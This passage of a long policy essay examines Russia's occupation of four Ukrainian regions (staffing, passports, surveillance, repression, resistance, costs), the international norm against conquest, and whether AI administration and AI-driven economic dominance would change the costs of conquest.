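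Russia found far fewer helpers in 2022. The Kherson regional council declared that the region belonged to Ukraine, and large crowds protested. In Melitopol, Russian forces kidnapped the mayor on 11 March, and the next day about 2,000 people demanded his release. Ukraine had just made collaboration a crime that carries up to 15 years in prison. The mayor of Kherson city kept municipal services running for two months under a Ukrainian flag, until Russian soldiers took over the town hall. They arrested him in June. The heads of the region's other 49 municipalities and districts had fled, been detained or openly joined the occupiers.

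That March, PONARS Eurasia's *Putin's Occupation Options for Ukraine* argued that such widespread defiance would make a long occupation untenable, and that Russia would more likely use the land as a bargaining chip. Instead, Russia annexed four regions in September 2022 and has since governed the parts it holds. The Ukrainian army drove it out of Kherson city and most of the Kharkiv region, but civilian refusal alone has not driven it out of anywhere. Refusal did delay the annexation referendums, which Russia postponed several times because it had no loyal administration to run them.

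Many who refused to cooperate also left, which made the territory easier to hold. More than half of the pre-war population fled, according to the publisher's summary of Lewis's *Occupation*. Most who stayed were hostile, but Russia still found local politicians to front its regime. The head of the Kherson administration, for example, had been the city's mayor until 2012. Sharp's theory of power relies on people who stay and withhold their work, but an occupier willing to lose those people can outlast their refusal.

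### Who fills the posts

Two studies seem to disagree about how many of the top officials are Russian. According to Meduza's *Who rules in occupied Ukraine?*, the investigative outlet Proekt looked at 36 people appointed to the occupied regions' governments in the months after the invasion and found that 33 were Russian citizens. Petrov's *The “Donbasisation” of Russia* (2025) finds that just under half of the officials ranked deputy prime minister or above were local in 2024.

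Proekt's figure covers only new appointments, whereas Petrov's covers everyone in office, including people who had run the Donbas republics for a decade. Proekt's breakdown by region makes this clear:

| Region | Ministers who were Russian citizens |
|---|---|
| Luhansk | 5 of 24 |
| Donetsk | 11 of 25 |
| Kherson | about three-quarters |
| Zaporizhzhia | all 5 |

Russians then held a little under half of the posts across the four governments. By 2024, they held a little over half of the top-level posts, by Petrov's count of a slightly different set. The two studies are consistent and suggest that Russia kept local people where it already had them and brought in officials where it didn't.

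In the lower ranks, Petrov says, a growing majority of civil servants come from Russia. Proekt also traced 49 mayors and district heads, only five of whom had done that kind of work before they joined the occupiers. Russia could fill these posts, but few of the people it found had the experience that made collaborators so useful to earlier empires.

Officials from Russia mostly come for money or promotion. They can earn two to three times their normal pay, and those on short postings get double. Many arrive through a patronage system in which a Russian region adopts an occupied town and lends it staff. They stay about 18 months on average, barely long enough to learn how a district works. Most newcomers who head a regional government rely on the team already there, partly because the Kremlin doesn't want these governments to look like occupation authorities. Petrov quotes an official who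 told Meduza that the territories were a "real school of corruption".

AI administration would have some attractions here. It would not require triple pay or leave after 18 months, and it would retain what it learned about a district. It would also have no need to steal from the reconstruction budget, although the people instructing it might still do so.

### Courts, offices and a dashboard

Russia has set up its own state institutions in the four regions it annexed in 2022. Beznosiuk (2025), in *Russia Builds Coercive State Apparatus in Ukraine's Occupied Territories*, counts 100 courts with 570 federal judges, 106 migration offices and more than 60 tax offices. Russia's property register now includes over 1.3 million properties there, and its Social Fund pays pensions and benefits to about 1.5 million people. In October 2025 the government finished connecting all four regional administrations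 to the Governor's Dashboard, a platform Moscow uses to track budgets, construction and officials' performance in real time.

The same regions are short of people who do practical work. Beznosiuk cites reports that health care has lacked up to 40 percent of its staff since 2023, and that schools in the occupied part of Kherson region were short of about 600 teachers in autumn 2025. Administrators have given teaching posts to laboratory assistants and janitors. In September 2025 parts of the Kherson region lost power because there weren't enough qualified energy workers. Many of these reports come from Ukrainian media, but Russia's own recruitment schemes also suggest shortages.

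Those schemes offer doctors and teachers a bonus of two million roubles, about $27,000, for working five years in a small town. *Russia's Resettlement Strategy in Occupied Ukraine* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, reports that the doctors' scheme had sent 46 medical workers to the Luhansk region since 2023 and was due to send 50 more in 2026. It also reports that the head of the occupation administration in the Donetsk region announced the arrival of three teachers for the 2025 school year.

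Importing staff can also drive away those who remain. Dikhtarenko describes a Ukrainian surgeon who operates beside a Russian colleague for a fraction of the pay and expects that colleague to become his boss. The Ukrainian may well move to Russia, where he can at least earn the same as everyone else.

Russia has had much more success running record-keeping offices than hospitals, schools and power lines. A pension office can use software and rules written in Moscow, and a few clerks can serve a whole district. A dashboard can show a minister that a hospital has no anaesthetist, but the minister still has to find one willing to work there.

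### How Russia controls the population

Russian control of occupied areas starts with screening people. In 2022, Russian forces detained people fleeing the fighting and interrogated them in so-called filtration camps. They arrested others at checkpoints after searching their phones, or at home, using lists of names and addresses that collaborators had drawn up. *They Came to ‘Liberate’ Us and Left Us with Nothing* (Friedrich, 2024) draws on 17 conversations with people who had lived under occupation. One person passed through nine checkpoints between Kherson city and a village in the region. Another needed a permit to travel between parts of Mariupol.

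Searches have continued long after the first chaotic months. In January 2026 the resistance group Atesh reported that soldiers in part of the Zaporizhzhia region had orders to detain people with Ukrainian apps on their phones (Beznosiuk, *Kremlin Institutionalizing 'Preventive Repression' in Ukraine's Occupied Territories*).

Russia next makes daily life depend on having a Russian passport. It first did this in Crimea in 2014, when it declared all residents to be citizens and gave them a month to refuse in writing. Those who refused had trouble finding work and lost free health care, according to *Why do Ukrainians living under occupation obtain Russian passports?* (2026) by the Ukrainian rights group ZMINA. In the territories Russia has seized since, people need the passport for medical insurance, pensions, formal jobs and school-leaving certificates. A 19-year-old from Donetsk told ZMINA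 that she took one so that her school would give her the certificate, which she wanted in order to enrol at a Ukrainian university.

By September 2023, Russia's interior ministry said it had granted citizenship to 2.2 million people in the four regions and that 83 percent of residents had applied. Domańska, Wiśniewska and Żochowski write in *Caught in the jaws of the 'russkiy mir'* that these figures can't be verified, but they have no doubt that residents were coerced. In March 2025 the interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, put the number of new passports at about 3.5 million.

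The occupation authorities are now pursuing people who still refuse Russian passports. According to Ukraine's military intelligence, Russian police and the security service, the FSB, raided homes across the occupied territories in the first ten days of October 2026, in an operation called "Illegal-2026". *Russia intensifies pressure on occupied Ukrainians without Russian passports* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports the Ukrainian agency's claim that people without passports are treated as foreigners and risk losing their jobs, their property or the right to stay. The agency also says that officials in the Luhansk region threatened parents with prison and the loss of their children. Occupation officials said that in an earlier phase in June they opened more than 300 cases and expelled more than 40 people in ten days. These numbers are small for a population of millions, probably because withholding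 pensions and medicine had already forced nearly everyone else to take a passport.

Property seizure relies on records too. Under rules that the Donetsk authorities adopted in 2024, it works like this:

1. Officials look for homes with unpaid utility bills or no entry in the Russian property register.
2. They declare such a home "ownerless".
3. After three months it passes to the municipality.
4. The municipality sells it or gives it to whomever it likes, often a Russian soldier, policeman or official.

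ISW reports that Mariupol had 13,000 "ownerless" homes by March 2026. A federal law of December 2025 extended the practice of declaring homes ownerless to all four regions. The state treats silence as proof that a home has no owner, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme treated silence as proof of a debt. Many owners are silent because they are dead or have fled, and those who want their homes back need Russian documents. Ukrainian sources say that sometimes the only evidence officials used was weeds growing near a house.

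Russia has also taken over the phone networks. In 2022 it forced the local provider in Kherson to cut its links with Ukraine and routed the provider's traffic through a company set up for Crimea. Shops sell SIM cards only to people who show identification, so the security services can link every call to a name. According to Velhan's *Russia increases pressure on residents of occupied territories*, in 2025 the authorities set a deadline of 1 November for re-registering SIM cards with Russian documents. Russia blocks most Western social networks and has restricted other messaging services. ISW judges in its *Russian Occupation Update, December 11, 2025* that the aim is probably to push people onto MAX, a Kremlin-controlled messenger.

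Children face similar monitoring. ISW reports that Crimean schools are to test a system for assessing pupils' behaviour, which Ukrainian officials fear will expose children with anti-Russian views. Parents who keep their children in Ukrainian online lessons risk raids and loss of custody, according to the New Lines Institute (2026).

People find ways around these controls. Several of Friedrich's interviewees knew where to get a Russian SIM card without registering it. Dikhtarenko says that teenagers chat secretly with friends who have escaped, and that they treasure Ukrainian films and music that could get them severely punished.

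Detention was mostly lawless at first. Ukrainian officials counted 415 people abducted in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region between March and July 2022, and investigators found torture chambers in Kherson after the Russians left. Russia has since given detention a legal form. The FSB opens a terrorism or treason case, which Beznosiuk says is often fabricated, and another agency draws up the charges. In late 2025, the rate of political prosecutions in Crimea was nearly five times the Russian average. Taradiuk (2026) reports in *News from occupied Ukraine* that in October 2026 a court sentenced a 77-year-old Crimean activist to 18 years for an alleged plot against a Russian-installed official. Taradiuk also reports that prosecutors sent a terrorism case against six teenagers in the Luhansk region to court that month.

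Finally, Russia brings in its own citizens. Estimates of how many have moved to Crimea since 2014 range from just over 200,000, in the Russian press, to a million. For the regions seized later, Russian planners drew up a scheme in March 2026 to settle about 114,000 people by 2045, or about 6,000 a year. That would add only about 3 percent to the population. But documents that Ukrainian partisans say they obtained in 2023 contain a forecast of 300,000 newcomers in Mariupol alone by 2035.

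Russians can get mortgages in the occupied territories at 2 percent. In one new Mariupol development, a 50-square-metre flat costs about 7.3 million roubles, or 30 years' pay at the average local wage estimated by a former adviser to the city's Ukrainian mayor. A Russian planning institute says newcomers have bought three-quarters of the flats sold in the city. An occupier with capable machines would not need to import settlers for their labour, but Russia also wants settlers to make the territory look Russian and to make it harder for Ukraine to take back.

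### How many police and soldiers it takes

In April 2024 the interior minister said nearly 14,000 police officers were serving in the four regions. Most had worked for local police forces before, and only a little over 800 had come from Russia. *Russia hires 14,000 police officers in occupied territories* (Ivashkiv, 2024) also cites ISW's figure of at least 35,000 members of the Rosgvardia, Russia's national guard. According to Ukraine's resistance centre, quoted by Kyiv Post, these guardsmen hunt for partisans, screen residents and patrol cities in armoured vehicles.

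Nobody has a reliable count of the people under Russian occupation. In 2022, Ukraine estimated that about 500,000 people remained in the Kherson region, while Russia estimated about 200,000. The 3.5 million Russian passports issued in the four regions are the best rough guide to their population, though some holders have since left or died. About 2.5 million more people live in Crimea.

If all the guardsmen were in the four regions, police and Rosgvardia together came to

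*(14,000 + 35,000) / 3,500 thousand = 14 per thousand*

inhabitants. That is already most of the way to the planners' 20 per thousand, and it leaves out the FSB and the army. Ukrainian military intelligence put all Russian personnel in Ukraine, including the Rosgvardia, at about 700,000 in 2025, according to Charter 97's *The State Security Service Of Ukraine Has Announced The Number Of Russian* (2025). Most of them are there to fight Ukraine's army, but their presence also deters anyone who is thinking of an uprising.

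Digital surveillance has evidently not let Russia hold the territory with a small garrison. It is hard to say how large a garrison Russia would need without the war, because some of the troops guard railways and depots against saboteurs whom Ukraine trains and supplies.

Russia also still depends on local policemen. Many of them presumably came from the forces of the Donbas republics, which had existed for eight years before the 2022 invasion. According to Beznosiuk, Russia gives the senior posts to its own officers and puts the FSB in charge of the whole force, which suggests that it doesn't fully trust the locals. But it would struggle to do without them. Kohanets's *Russia Deploys Non-Police Personnel to Street Duties* reports that Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claimed in June 2026 that the Russian interior ministry was short of 212,000 staff and was about to put office workers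 on street duty. A shortage like that would give Russia good reason to buy patrol robots if they worked.

### Resistance

The open protests of spring 2022 have ended. Members of a movement called Yellow Ribbon still leave ribbons and leaflets in public places, and have put up QR codes linking to Ukrainian news and software for bypassing censorship. These acts mainly show other residents that they are not alone.

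Information is probably the more valuable contribution. Domańska and colleagues see many signs that Ukraine's security service has an extensive network of informants in the territories. Someone who photographs a fuel depot can do far more damage than he could with a rifle, because Ukraine can destroy the depot with missiles and drones. If the occupying power had already defeated every hostile army, informants would have no army to send their photographs to.

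Saboteurs mostly attack railways. In October 2025 they derailed a military train in the Zaporizhzhia region and damaged more than 70 metres of track, according to Ukrainian military media cited by Beznosiuk. Atesh claimed an attack on a line near Simferopol, in Crimea, the following month. Russia says little about such incidents, so outsiders usually have only the Ukrainian account.

Domańska and colleagues write that by October 2023 attacks had killed more than a dozen members of the occupation authorities, most of them in late summer and autumn 2022. The total may be slightly too high, since it includes Kirill Stremousov, the deputy head of the Kherson administration, who according to Eurozine died in a car accident. The killings gave anyone considering a post another reason to refuse.

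Domańska and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Russia's troops, secret services and mass repression had removed any prospect of a guerrilla movement or other organised resistance. Sabotage reported since then makes that conclusion look too strong, but the resistance has not taken a town or made any district ungovernable. Beznosiuk writes that the occupation "has secured obedience but not allegiance," but thinks the resistance does not threaten Russia's hold on the territory.

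He also argues that resistance is making repression more expensive, citing a planned rise in Russia's security and law enforcement budget from about 2.5 trillion roubles in 2026 to 2.7 trillion in 2028. This is weak evidence because the budget covers all of Russia, and inflation at the central bank's target of 4 percent a year would offset the entire increase.

### What the territories cost Russia

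Money in occupied Ukraine flows from the occupier to the territory, unlike in occupied France. Moscow planned to send the four regions' budgets almost 411 billion roubles (about $5 billion) in 2023, nearly 90 percent of their revenue. The Russian economy ministry expected the regions' output to be about two trillion roubles that year, so the planned subsidy equalled about a fifth of their expected output. Domańska and colleagues, who give these figures, warn that the ministry's forecast is not very reliable.

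The draft budget published in October 2026 sets aside another 865 billion roubles over three years for the state programme to rebuild and develop the four regions, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti:

| Year | Billion roubles |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 293.8 |
| 2028 | 290.1 |
| 2029 | 281.7 |

In November, parliament added 17 billion roubles for the occupied regions, according to Meduza's *Russian State Duma approves 2027–2029 federal budget in second reading* (2026). At 75 roubles to the dollar, the programme's 2027 allocation is about $3.9 billion, or roughly $1,100 for each of 3.5 million inhabitants. This figure covers only one programme, so it can't be compared directly with the 2023 grants. The full cost must be considerably higher, since it also includes pensions, police and contributions from other Russian regions.

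Even so, civilian rule costs Russia far less than the war. The budget that Vladimir Putin signed on 30 November 2026 gives the military 17.1 trillion roubles in 2027, according to Meduza's *Putin signs Russia's 2027–2029 budget* (2026). That is 58 times what the development programme gets. If AI administration halved the cost of governing the regions, Russia's total spending would barely fall.

Domańska and colleagues describe businesspeople close to the Kremlin who seized factories in the occupied territories and shipped the machinery to Russia, and contractors who won reconstruction work without a tender. The state pays for the territories while these people profit, so losses to the treasury don't necessarily create pressure to leave. The Kremlin also values the land for its own sake and as a way to put pressure on Ukraine.

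### What software has replaced

The digital systems described here are mostly databases, filters and records of who called whom. They have affected the five tasks of rule unevenly.

| Task | What digital systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Tie phone traffic to named users; show which homes lack a Russian registration | Search phones at checkpoints, question travellers, inform on neighbours |
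| Administering | Link pensions, property and vehicles to Russian records; let Moscow monitor officials | Issue passports, try cases, decide which homes are "ownerless" |
| Enforcing | Block websites and cut off services | Patrol, raid homes, arrest and interrogate |
| Services and production | Pay out pensions and benefits | Treat patients, teach, repair power and water lines |
| Being obeyed without force | Make a passport the condition for ordinary life | Run schools, elections and propaganda |

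Software has reduced Russia's need for local clerks more than its need for other local collaborators. Town hall collaborators used to be valuable because they knew who owned which house and who was entitled to what. Officials in Moscow can now look up much of that in registers. Software also does some of the work of informers, since records from a registered phone show whom its owner talks to.

The passport rules matter most for the argument about occupation by machine because they show how an occupier can get millions of people to comply without sending a policeman to each of them. A pensioner who needs a passport to get insulin will go to the migration office on her own. Once she is on the register, each further demand is easier to make, and the authorities can save their raids for the few who stay away. With AI, the authorities could run such a system with fewer clerks and detect sooner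 when someone dropped out of it. But people know that the FSB enforces the rules, so their obedience still depends on force, even if less of it is visible.

The compliance is also shallow. A Russian passport shows that its holder needed a pension or a school certificate, but very little about whom she supports. That may be enough for an occupier that only wants taxes and quiet. It is much less useful for finding someone who photographs fuel depots, since that person very likely has a Russian passport too.

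Today's AI could do more of the work in the right-hand column. It could search a phone in seconds, listen to calls that officers have no time for, draft rulings for the 570 judges and teach some of the lessons that Kherson has no teachers for. It could also help hospitals make better use of the doctors they have. It would do less for the power network, where people still have to climb pylons.

All of this also depends on working networks, which the war often disrupts. Dikhtarenko describes towns near the front with ruined infrastructure, no mobile internet and strict checkpoints. Taradiuk reports that in Oleshky, a town on the Dnipro where about 2,000 people remain, residents are short of food, water and electricity, and mines and drones make the roads deadly. Russian soldiers there still question people in person at checkpoints.

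## Kuwait, Crimea and the annexations of 2022: what conquest costs abroad

Russia counts Oleshky as one of its own towns, but hardly any other government does. Their refusal matters a good deal to Russian banks and exporters, though little to a soldier at a checkpoint in the town, because other states can make an occupation expensive without going near the territory. An occupier with capable robots would have the same problem, since robot patrols can't stop a foreign bank from blocking a payment.

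### The rule against taking territory by force

For most of history, governments accepted that a state owned the land it won in war. In 1928 most of the world's governments signed or joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan seized Manchuria three years later. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would recognise no gains made in breach of the pact. The League of Nations adopted the same policy, but Japan kept Manchuria until 1945.

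The UN Charter of 1945 made the rule more explicit. Article 2(4) forbids governments to attack or threaten another country's territory or independence. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* treats this article as the rule's clearest statement. In 1970 the General Assembly added that no state should recognise territorial gains made by force as legal.

Non-recognition works mostly through paperwork. In May 2022 a Russian ship tried to deliver grain from Crimea to Egypt, which turned the ship away because Ukraine said the grain was stolen. Lebanon also refused it, and the ship went to Syria. The EU does not accept Russian passports issued in the occupied regions. Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, stayed out of Crimea until 2023 for fear of sanctions. That year, a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Ukraine's state gas company $5 billion for property seized in Crimea.

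Governments can refuse to recognise a conquest for decades without forcing the conqueror out. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940, but they regained their independence only when the Soviet Union was collapsing. Joseph O'Mahoney argues in *Denying the Spoils of War* (2018) that governments withhold recognition mainly to preserve the rule against conquest for future cases, which seems to fit the Baltic case.

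Governments have also tolerated some conquests. India took Goa from Portugal in 1961 and suffered very little for it. Australia recognised Indonesia's annexation of East Timor. The United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020.

### Three annexations and three responses

| | Kuwait | Crimea | Four Ukrainian regions |
|---|---|---|---|
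| Annexation | 8 August 1990 | 18 March 2014 | 30 September 2022 |
| Security Council | Declared it void, 15 to 0 | 13 of 15 against the referendum; Russia vetoed | 10 of 15 against the annexation; Russia vetoed |
| General Assembly (for Ukraine, against, abstaining) | | 100, 11, 58 | 143, 5, 35 |
| Sanctions | Almost all trade | Visa bans, later limits on finance and oil technology | Central bank reserves, banks, oil, technology |
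| Estimated loss | About half of yearly output | About 1% of output over five years | Over 5% of output by late 2023, war included |
| Military response | War by an American-led coalition | Very little | Arms, training and intelligence for Ukraine |
| Result | Reversed in under seven months | Russia still holds it | Russia holds most of it |

Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in August 1990. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August, two days before Saddam Hussein declared the annexation. By December the embargo had cut off more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports, according to the CIA's director, William Webster, who saw no sign that it would make Saddam leave soon. The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott put the cost at about half of Iraq's national output. Iraq still stayed until a coalition with more than 500,000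 American troops drove it out in February 1991.

Iraq also failed to get hold of Kuwait's foreign investments, which were worth perhaps $100 billion and made up much of the country's wealth. Western governments froze them within hours of the invasion, then let the exiled Kuwaiti government use them to support its citizens abroad and pay around $16 billion towards the war against Iraq. Other countries covered nearly all of America's $61 billion bill for the war. Iraq paid $52.4 billion in compensation out of its oil revenue, finishing in 2022.

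Few later conquerors have faced anything similar, and Iraq was unusually easy to punish. It had no nuclear weapons and no veto in the Security Council, and its old patron, the Soviet Union, was cooperating with Washington. It had also annexed an entire UN member state, which would have given it about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves and put its army on the Saudi border. Even a government that cared nothing for international law had good reasons to want Iraq out.

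Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 drew a much weaker response. Russia took the peninsula with almost no fighting, and Western governments at first only suspended Russia from the G8 and barred some officials from travelling. They imposed restrictions on Russian banks and oil technology in late July, after a Russian missile fired from separatist territory in the Donbas brought down a Malaysian airliner and killed 298 people. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2019 that sanctions had reduced Russian growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 2014, and that cheaper oil had reduced it by roughly three times as much. In 2015 European companies agreed to help build a second gas pipeline from Russia to Germany under the Baltic Sea.

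The response in 2022 was far larger. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. They also cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payments network and restricted technology sales to Russia. In the first three years of the war, donors allocated about €267 billion in aid to Ukraine, roughly half of it military, according to the Kiel Institute, a German research centre. Russia's gas exports to Europe collapsed, and in 2023 Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than two decades. Finland and Sweden joined NATO.

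Russia's economy nevertheless held up much better than most people expected. In April 2022 the IMF forecast that it would shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by little more than 1 percent, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years. China and India, which had abstained in the General Assembly, bought the oil that Europe no longer wanted.

### What annexation costs apart from the war

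The American Treasury estimated in December 2023 that Russia's economy was more than 5 percent smaller than forecast before the invasion. On an economy of about $2 trillion, that is a loss of some $100 billion a year. Russia expected the four annexed regions to produce about $24 billion in 2023. Even taking all of that output would have recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

But that $100 billion is the cost of the whole invasion, and nobody has a good way to work out how much of it is due to the annexation. Most of the sanctions date from the spring of 2022, months before Russia declared the regions its own. The EU adopted another package the week after the annexation, including the legal basis for a cap on Russian oil prices, but the heaviest measures were already in place. The war also reduced Russian output by sending workers to the front or abroad, while weapons orders and record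 export earnings from the 2022 price shock raised it. Comparing Russia's output with an old forecast measures all these effects together.

Crimea provides the closest thing to an estimate of the economic cost of annexation with hardly any fighting, and that cost was low. Even the IMF's figure of 1 percent overstates it, because the harsher sanctions were a response to the war in the Donbas. A power with a large technological lead might win quickly and with few deaths, as Russia did in 2014, so foreign outrage may do little to restrain it. But Kuwait also fell quickly, and that did not help Iraq. The obvious difference is that Iraq tried to abolish a state rather than take part of one.

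### Did the rule change behaviour?

Mark Zacher made the case for the rule in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). He found that about 80 percent of territorial wars in the three centuries before 1945 ended with land changing hands, against about 30 percent afterwards, and that no state had succeeded in a major seizure of territory since 1976. He attributed the change to Western governments' belief that stable borders prevent war, and to other states' interest in keeping their existing borders.

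Tanisha Fazal counts the deaths of whole states instead. In *State Death* (2007), she found that 66 of the 207 states that had existed since 1816 had died, 50 of them violently, and that violent deaths almost stopped after 1945. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) attributes the drop to a norm against conquest that the United States did much to promote. But Fazal points out that Woodrow Wilson found it easier to defend other countries' borders because the United States had by then finished conquering its own territory.

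In *The Internationalists* (2017), the lawyers Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro mainly credit the 1928 pact outlawing war for the decline of conquest. Under the old law, a conqueror gained legal title to the territory it took, and neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so they could not lawfully impose sanctions on an aggressor. The pact reversed both rules. By their count, the average state's chance of losing territory to conquest in a given year fell from 1.33 percent between 1816 and 1928 to 0.17 percent after 1948, or from about once in 75 years to once in nearly 600.

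Dan Altman disagrees with much of this. For *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he collected new data on attempts by one state's forces to take territory from another and keep it, leaving out raids and occupations meant to be temporary. He counted attempts however small the territory and whether or not they led to war. Older datasets often missed islands and border posts that changed hands without a battle. His book *Taking Territory*, published in May 2026, extends the list to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

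Attempts to take a whole country became rare after 1945, as Fazal says, but attempts to take part of one remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945 a state typically started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area and bets that the owner will accept the loss rather than fight, a move Altman calls a fait accompli. In an earlier article he counted 112 such seizures from 1918 to 2016, and only 13 cases in which an open threat made a government hand over territory.

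Altman concludes that states avoid taking territory in ways likely to start a war, but are much less bothered by the taking itself. He thinks conquest declined because war declined. If the rule against conquest had caused the decline, seizures of small, poorly defended places should have declined too, and they haven't. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, add that neither the material value of these places nor the people living there explains most of the seizures. States often take them to be seen taking them, and the career interests of military officers play a part.

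Other explanations compete with the norm. Engelsberg Ideas' *Revisionism reconsidered* gives nuclear weapons much of the credit for deterring invasion, and suggests that fixed borders may have pushed some quarrels into civil and proxy wars. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) questions whether the post-war order produced the norm, and looks at restraint among nineteenth-century empires.

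The two camps disagree more about causes than about facts. Zacher, Fazal, and Hathaway and Shapiro mostly measure large losses, which fell, while Altman counts an uninhabited reef the same as a province. The three annexations fit his explanation fairly well, since Russia took Crimea with almost no bloodshed and little other loss. They also fit the view of the norm's defenders, because 143 governments voted against the annexation of Kherson, though most had nothing at stake there.

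Altman found that states increasingly seized places with few inhabitants and no garrison, because taking them was less likely to start a war. Most of the conquests that states have got away with therefore gave them few people to govern. Robots and AI administration would make a populated province cheaper to run, but the state that lost it would be no more likely to accept the loss.

### Pressure on the rule since 2025

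The United States spent decades promoting the rule against conquest and has recently put it in doubt. In early 2025 President Trump refused to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland or the Panama Canal, spoke of Canada as the 51st state and proposed that the United States take over Gaza. That February the General Assembly again backed Ukraine's territorial integrity, but with only 93 votes in favour and 65 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among the 18 countries that voted against.

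American proposals for peace in Ukraine have also moved towards accepting Russia's gains. Under a plan that leaked in November 2025, countries including the United States would have treated Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as de facto Russian. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) relays The Economist's outline of a newer plan, from October. Ukraine would drop its bid to join NATO in return for investment and EU membership, the Donbas would become a demilitarised zone, and sanctions on Russia would be eased. Putin told an interviewer that it was inappropriate to talk about Ukrainian losses because the land was "the territory of historical Russia".

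The offers have kept changing. In November American negotiators suggested redrawing the borders of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions so that Putin could claim all of the Donbas on paper without Ukraine giving up the cities it holds, according to The Economist as summarised by NV (2026). CNA's *US proposes Ukraine cede territory in exchange for joining NATO* (2026) reports that days later Zelensky described a proposal for Ukraine to cede land in exchange for joining NATO. That is close to the opposite of October's terms. Washington wants an agreement by January because it fears that support for Ukraine will grow in the new Congress, according to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026).

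In late November Zelensky offered to freeze the war along the current front line. Cook (2026), in *Zelensky Says He Is Making a 'Very Big Compromise' to Putin*, reports that Russia still wants a deal to legitimise its control of all four regions, including the parts it hasn't captured. Under a freeze, Russia would keep the land without legal title, and the questions of the frozen reserves and the arbitration awards would remain unresolved. A recognised transfer would settle many of those questions in Russia's favour. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that international recognition in particular could tempt other powers to attempt conquests of their own.

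*Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) recounts Trump's months of threats to annex Greenland. On 22 September 2026, he instead signed a security agreement with Denmark and Greenland. *Trump once vowed to ‘own’ Greenland. He settled for something far less* (Irish Times, 2026) describes diplomats who spent months on the wording and waited for the right moment to show it to him.

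The Greenland agreement lets the United States expand its existing base, open two more defence areas and negotiate for further sites. It has no end date and bars non-NATO bases unless the parties agree otherwise, but it reaffirms Danish sovereignty and can't take effect until parliamentary procedures are complete (The Dispute Index, *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim*, 2026). On 26 November Trump said "we got Greenland", and a Danish official replied that he hadn't (Percival, *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*, 2026).

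In Gartzke's terms, the United States bought what it had threatened to take. It gets bases and a veto over rivals' bases without having to govern 57,000 Greenlanders. The deal doesn't prove that the rule restrained Trump, since Denmark is an ally and the terms were good. But if the world's strongest power can get most of what it wants from a territory by agreement, it has little use for an occupation, even an automated one.

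### What a dominant power would still have to fear

A power with a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense could by definition ignore all of this. The harder case is a power whose lead is very large but falls short of that. Automation in the occupied territory would help it very little with the following problems.

Other countries could stop selling the conqueror chips, minerals or machine parts, including parts for its robots. Russia found other buyers and suppliers because China and India didn't join the sanctions. A conqueror that frightened every country at once would have fewer alternative trading partners.

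**Alliances.** Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states band together against whoever threatens them most, who may not be the strongest. Finland had lived beside Russia for decades without joining NATO, but applied within three months after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. William Wohlforth took the opposing view in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that America's lead was too big for an alliance against it to succeed. Both could be right, since the United States was not annexing territory in 1999.

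Russia's nuclear arsenal is a large part of why no coalition sent an army to reverse its annexations, as one did in Kuwait. The arsenal has been less useful for protecting the annexed land from Ukraine. In September 2022 Putin promised to defend Russian territory by all available means, but six weeks after the annexation Ukraine retook the city of Kherson and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. A dominant power that conquered territory would face nuclear threats from any nuclear state that thought it was next to be conquered. Being richer than those states wouldn't remove this danger, since even North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, has a nuclear arsenal.

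Neighbouring countries can help the resistance. The Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan, and Ukraine supplies the saboteurs who blow up Russian railways. A neighbour can cheaply send drones and forged documents across the border. To stop this, the conqueror would have to seal the border or occupy the neighbour too.

An occupier can record a new owner for a mine in its own register, but a foreign buyer might still lose the ore to the previous owner in court. The occupier loses least from this risk when it uses the ore itself.

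A conqueror can avoid some of these penalties by not annexing the territory. Fazal observes that the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq were violent state deaths, but that they left the maps much as they were. No government put sanctions on the United States for occupying Iraq, and within weeks of the fall of Baghdad the Security Council acknowledged the Americans and British as occupying powers. Thirteen years earlier, it had banned trade with Iraq over the invasion of Kuwait. A dominant power could keep the old flag and a nominal local government while its AI systems governed. How much responsibility it escaped would depend on how courts applied the test of effective control discussed for Gaza. It would also need a few locals willing to serve as nominal ministers, but they would not need to be capable administrators.

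### Whether enough wealth would remove the limit

Most of these fears assume that the occupier needs something from other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a leader in AI might stop needing them, without attacking anyone. Once machines can do all kinds of work, output can buy more workers, who produce more output, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In the essay's simple model, an economy that starts at *Y₀* reaches

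*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)*

after *t* years, where *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another and grows at 2 percent a year against 1 percent. After 40 years it is six times as large, and after 49 years it is 51 times as large. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would still be twice as large.

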